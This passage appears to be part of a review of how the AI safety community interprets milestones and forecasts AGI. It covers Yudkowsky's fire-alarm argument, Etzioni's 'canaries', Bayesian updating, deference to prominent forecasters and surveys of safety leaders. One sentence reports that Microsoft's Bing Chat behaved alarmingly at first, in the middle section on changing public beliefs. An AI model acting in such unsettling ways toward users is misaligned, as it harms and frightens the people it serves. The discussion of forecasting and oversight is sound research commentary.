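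Mowshowitz agreed with Yudkowsky's main conclusion but argued in *Seek Fair Expectations of Others' Models* that the question was unfair. Even a researcher with a perfect model would have had to decide whether "very confident" meant 90% or 99%, think of many possible feats, and pick the least impressive. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, was listening and might have set his company to work on whatever they named. A panellist would look foolish if AI then mastered their example, and would gain little from being right. Mowshowitz thought the panellists seemed to have gone silent to think, which is what the questioner should have wanted.

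A reader defended the question because the panellists' opinions could influence policy. The reader thought that if the panellists were going to tell an important meeting that AGI was far away, it was fair to ask them in public what they based this on.

### May a forecaster ignore impressive results?

Mowshowitz also questioned whether people must be able to make short-range forecasts to make long-range ones. One of his readers made the same point using the example of climate scientists, who can predict a long-term trend without predicting the weather. Mowshowitz concluded that impressive advances could reasonably leave someone's timeline almost unchanged if they think AGI needs a kind of thought that machine learning will never produce, or that so much work remains that even very fast progress would take decades.

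A commenter objected that this reasoning could explain away every achievement. If a forecaster doesn't change their timeline after either successes or failures, no result can show that they are wrong. If they lengthen it after failures but never shorten it after successes, they are breaking the rules of probability.

The commenter was right about the second case, but Mowshowitz had only said that people perhaps shouldn't update *much*, which can be consistent. The researcher who gives a win a 0.50 chance if AGI is near and 0.45 if it isn't would raise the probability that AGI is near from 20% to only 22% after one win. Ten such wins, if independent, would raise it to 42%, while five wins and five losses would leave it at about 21%. A forecaster can reasonably update little on each result, but should still add up a long run of successes.

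### Canaries

People who want to wait for a sign before preparing for AGI need to say which sign they are waiting for. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher and a well-known sceptic about AI risk, suggested several in *MIT Technology Review* in February 2020. He called them canaries, after the birds that warned coal miners of poisonous gas:

- AI that formulates its own learning problems, as a person does when deciding to learn to drive and practising the difficult parts
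- cars that drive themselves as well as people do
- AI doctors that can interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues
- AI that can pass limited versions of the Turing test, such as a substantive conversation on a rich topic

Etzioni excluded games because he thought people did most of the work by framing the problem and designing the solution. He credited AlphaGo's victory to the DeepMind team and noted that AlphaZero had not substantially broadened its scope since 2017.

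*Response to Oren Etzioni* agrees that progress in games is far from conclusive evidence, and that AGI would be close once AI could do most of the things on Etzioni's list of canaries, or warning signs. But Etzioni also promised "ample time" after the first canary died to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do. The response points out that the two claims can't both be true, because if a canary's death means that AGI is near, people who waited for it may have too little time left. It compares waiting to cutting the budget for disease control until an epidemic has started.

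Some preparation is useful only if it comes early. One commenter's example was finding out which current research path is most likely to lead to an AGI that people can use safely, which helps only if developers can still choose between paths. In Etzioni's favour, Aryeh Englander noted in *New article from Oren Etzioni* that companies would have to solve limited safety problems before they could deploy self-driving cars and AI doctors. Those solutions may or may not also work for AGI.

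General-purpose models can now hold a substantive conversation on almost any topic, so at least one of the warning signs, or "canaries", has appeared. This did not produce agreement that AGI was near. The first canary on the list is harder to judge, because Claude now leads some of Anthropic's AI research, but models did badly when METR asked them to design new tests.

*Response to Oren Etzioni* also criticizes Etzioni for choosing his canaries by intuition. Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, proposed a more systematic method for identifying early warning signs. They described it as a prototype and tried it on two examples, AI that could undermine democracy and progress towards "high-level machine intelligence". They hoped these signs would help governments act before a technology arrived and give more people a say in the response. A careful method can make the choice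 of signs less arbitrary, but people also need to agree on what to do when one appears.

### Building an alarm

Grace agreed with about half of Yudkowsky's essay but thought he was wrong about how fire alarms work. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people surrounded by calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was ringing. A fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester in 1979 killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Some customers reportedly wanted to finish their meals even though they could see the smoke and hear the alarm.

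Grace thinks fire alarms often work because an authority has decided in advance that people must leave. A university official can write that rule without being in a smoky room or having to look frightened. She thought Stephen Hawking's public concern about AI was arguably more like a fire alarm than AlphaGo was, because Hawking took responsibility for judging the danger. People who watch an AI win a game have to judge the danger for themselves.

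Grace also doubted that people need a single decisive event. One person mentions a worry, others take it a little more seriously, and concern gradually grows or fades. Concern about the ozone layer and about early genetic engineering began with small groups of scientists and spread without any event that convinced everyone at once. More recently, according to *AI scares and changing public beliefs*, Microsoft's Bing Chat behaved so alarmingly at first that some people who had doubted the dangers of AI seemed to take them more seriously.

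Forecasters who changed their minds in 2026 did so for different reasons, which looks more like the gradual agreement Grace described than like people all waiting for a single signal. But gradual agreement can come too late. Grace was more worried about AI than the average person, and suspected that society as a whole would not act in time.

She advises anyone who wants a fire alarm for AGI to build one by choosing a measurable benchmark before anyone has a reason to be embarrassed about it, persuading respected authorities to agree on what precautions should follow when AI reaches it, and publishing how close AI is. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay wrote that people respond to fire alarms partly because they did fire drills at school. Even a somewhat arbitrary AI milestone might work as an alarm if people had practised responding to it.

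Individuals can also set themselves a trigger, as Christiano did with an olympiad gold medal and a LessWrong writer did with human-level Diplomacy. This makes it harder for them to lower their standards without noticing. But other people aren't bound by it, and the LessWrong writer's alarm about Diplomacy did not persuade every reader.

In their safety frameworks, AI companies try to turn such triggers into policy by linking a named capability to precautions. It is hard to write a threshold that people can't dispute. Anthropic's, for example, is a doubling of the pace of AI progress. METR's range of estimates for the company included figures well below and well above a doubling, and Cotra and the company disagreed about whether it had already reached the threshold.

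The dispute concerns one number, so it is narrower than a dispute about whether AGI is near, and better measurements could settle it. But the company that has to take the precautions also holds much of the evidence. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports that people at a February 2026 meeting on existential risk widely agreed that current frameworks are necessary but insufficient, and that voluntary commitments need independent oversight.

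### Arguments and authority

When evidence is hard to interpret, people may rely on whoever interprets it most confidently. In the 2016 LessWrong thread about AlphaGo, the critic who had called Go a toy problem thought this was happening. The critic complained that people were not updating on what experts said, and that their attitude was "EY said X on facebook, time for me to change my opinion", where "EY" is Yudkowsky.

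One reader replied that Yudkowsky had made a good argument, and that it was uncharitable to call this deference to a tribal authority. Another pointed to highly upvoted criticisms of Yudkowsky as evidence that the community rewarded dissent. A third partly agreed with the critic, saying that few members knew current machine-learning research well and that a social club has few checks to keep its opinions tied to reality.

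The readers could have been sincere and still given the argument extra weight because Yudkowsky made it. A reader who responds only to the argument should find it equally persuasive from a stranger, and should move back toward their earlier view if one of its steps fails. One commenter in the thread had objected that the argument proved too much, but too few readers gave numbers to show whether they moved back.

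Deference also makes it easy to count the same evidence more than once. Suppose an argument should double a reader's odds that AGI is near, raising the probability from 20% to 33%. If the reader hears it from three people who all got it from Yudkowsky, and doubles the odds each time as if the arguments were independent, the probability reaches 67%.

Some members of the community have tried to limit deference. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* asks people to say when they have adopted someone else's forecast. Under Ord's *Broad timelines*, a commenter gave estimates close to their own independent view to avoid starting a cascade of deference. A LessWrong moderator promoted Mowshowitz's reply partly because they wanted to see more good counterarguments to Yudkowsky. Even so, one reader thought that Yudkowsky had "guru status" and that people welcomed disagreement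 with him only from other high-status members.

In an October 2022 survey, more people said they deferred to Cotra on AI timelines than to Yudkowsky. *Deference on AI timelines* reports that 91 users of LessWrong and the EA Forum named up to three people they deferred to most. They named themselves and Cotra most, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Yudkowsky was in the next group with Kokotajlo, Christiano and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

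The survey could not check whether people who named themselves had formed their own views. Respondents may have wanted to look independent, and the survey did not define how much thought an independent view requires. The authorities also influence one another. The survey's organisers grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views rest on similar assumptions or arguments, so someone who consults all three may hear much the same argument from each.

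*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes how a newcomer might absorb these views. An imaginary computer science student joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the online forums and takes a job building language models. The same community shapes what the student believes about AI, which career they choose and what they read at work. Ahmed and colleagues argue that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other in this way.

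Many safety researchers learned how to interpret milestones from the same few writers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their views independently. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* suggests that by building an intellectual ecosystem outside universities, these researchers may have lost some of academia's strengths. Their shared training doesn't show that the community's forecasts are wrong, and fields such as medicine also train their own members and teach them what counts as evidence.

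### What surveys of the community ask

No published survey of safety researchers seems to have asked about games, or about what evidence changed their timelines. The closest ones asked about conclusions instead. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed safety researchers about which work would most reduce existential risk and what mistakes the community had made. The 2022 survey asked whose forecasts people trusted.

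In the February 2026 survey of safety leaders, 59 respondents gave the year by which they thought AGI had an even chance of arriving. The median answer was 2033, and individual answers ranged from 2027 to 2045. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. It also covered respondents' views on risks and priorities, but had no question about the reasons for their dates.

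Critics questioned how well the respondents represented the community. One guessed that the kinds of people invited accounted for about 30% of thinking on AI safety and existential risk. Another listed groups with different outlooks, including MIRI, PauseAI and academic machine-learning researchers. A third pointed out that people who think AGI is very far away are less likely to become safety leaders.

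The same selection effect would distort a survey of today's safety researchers about games. Someone who saw AlphaGo as a sign that AGI was near had a reason to join the field, while someone who found it unimpressive may have stayed in another career. Even an accurate survey could therefore exaggerate how persuasive AlphaGo was to the people who saw it.

Forum posts are good evidence of which arguments people made, and when. They can also show how a person's view changed, especially if that person gave numbers, as Christiano and Cotra did. They can't show how common a view was, because someone who changed their forecast a lot because of a match has more reason to write about it than someone who didn't, and many people who work full-time on AI safety may never post at all. Prominent members matter more than their numbers suggest because others defer to them, so their posts are evidence of influence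 as well as opinion.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay who had helped run surveys of machine-learning researchers suggested a better survey, which would ask researchers what their personal fire alarm would be and follow up later. Another reader suggested also asking how much warning that alarm would give. If safety researchers answered both questions before the next famous result, the follow-up could show how many of them changed their forecasts as they had said they would.
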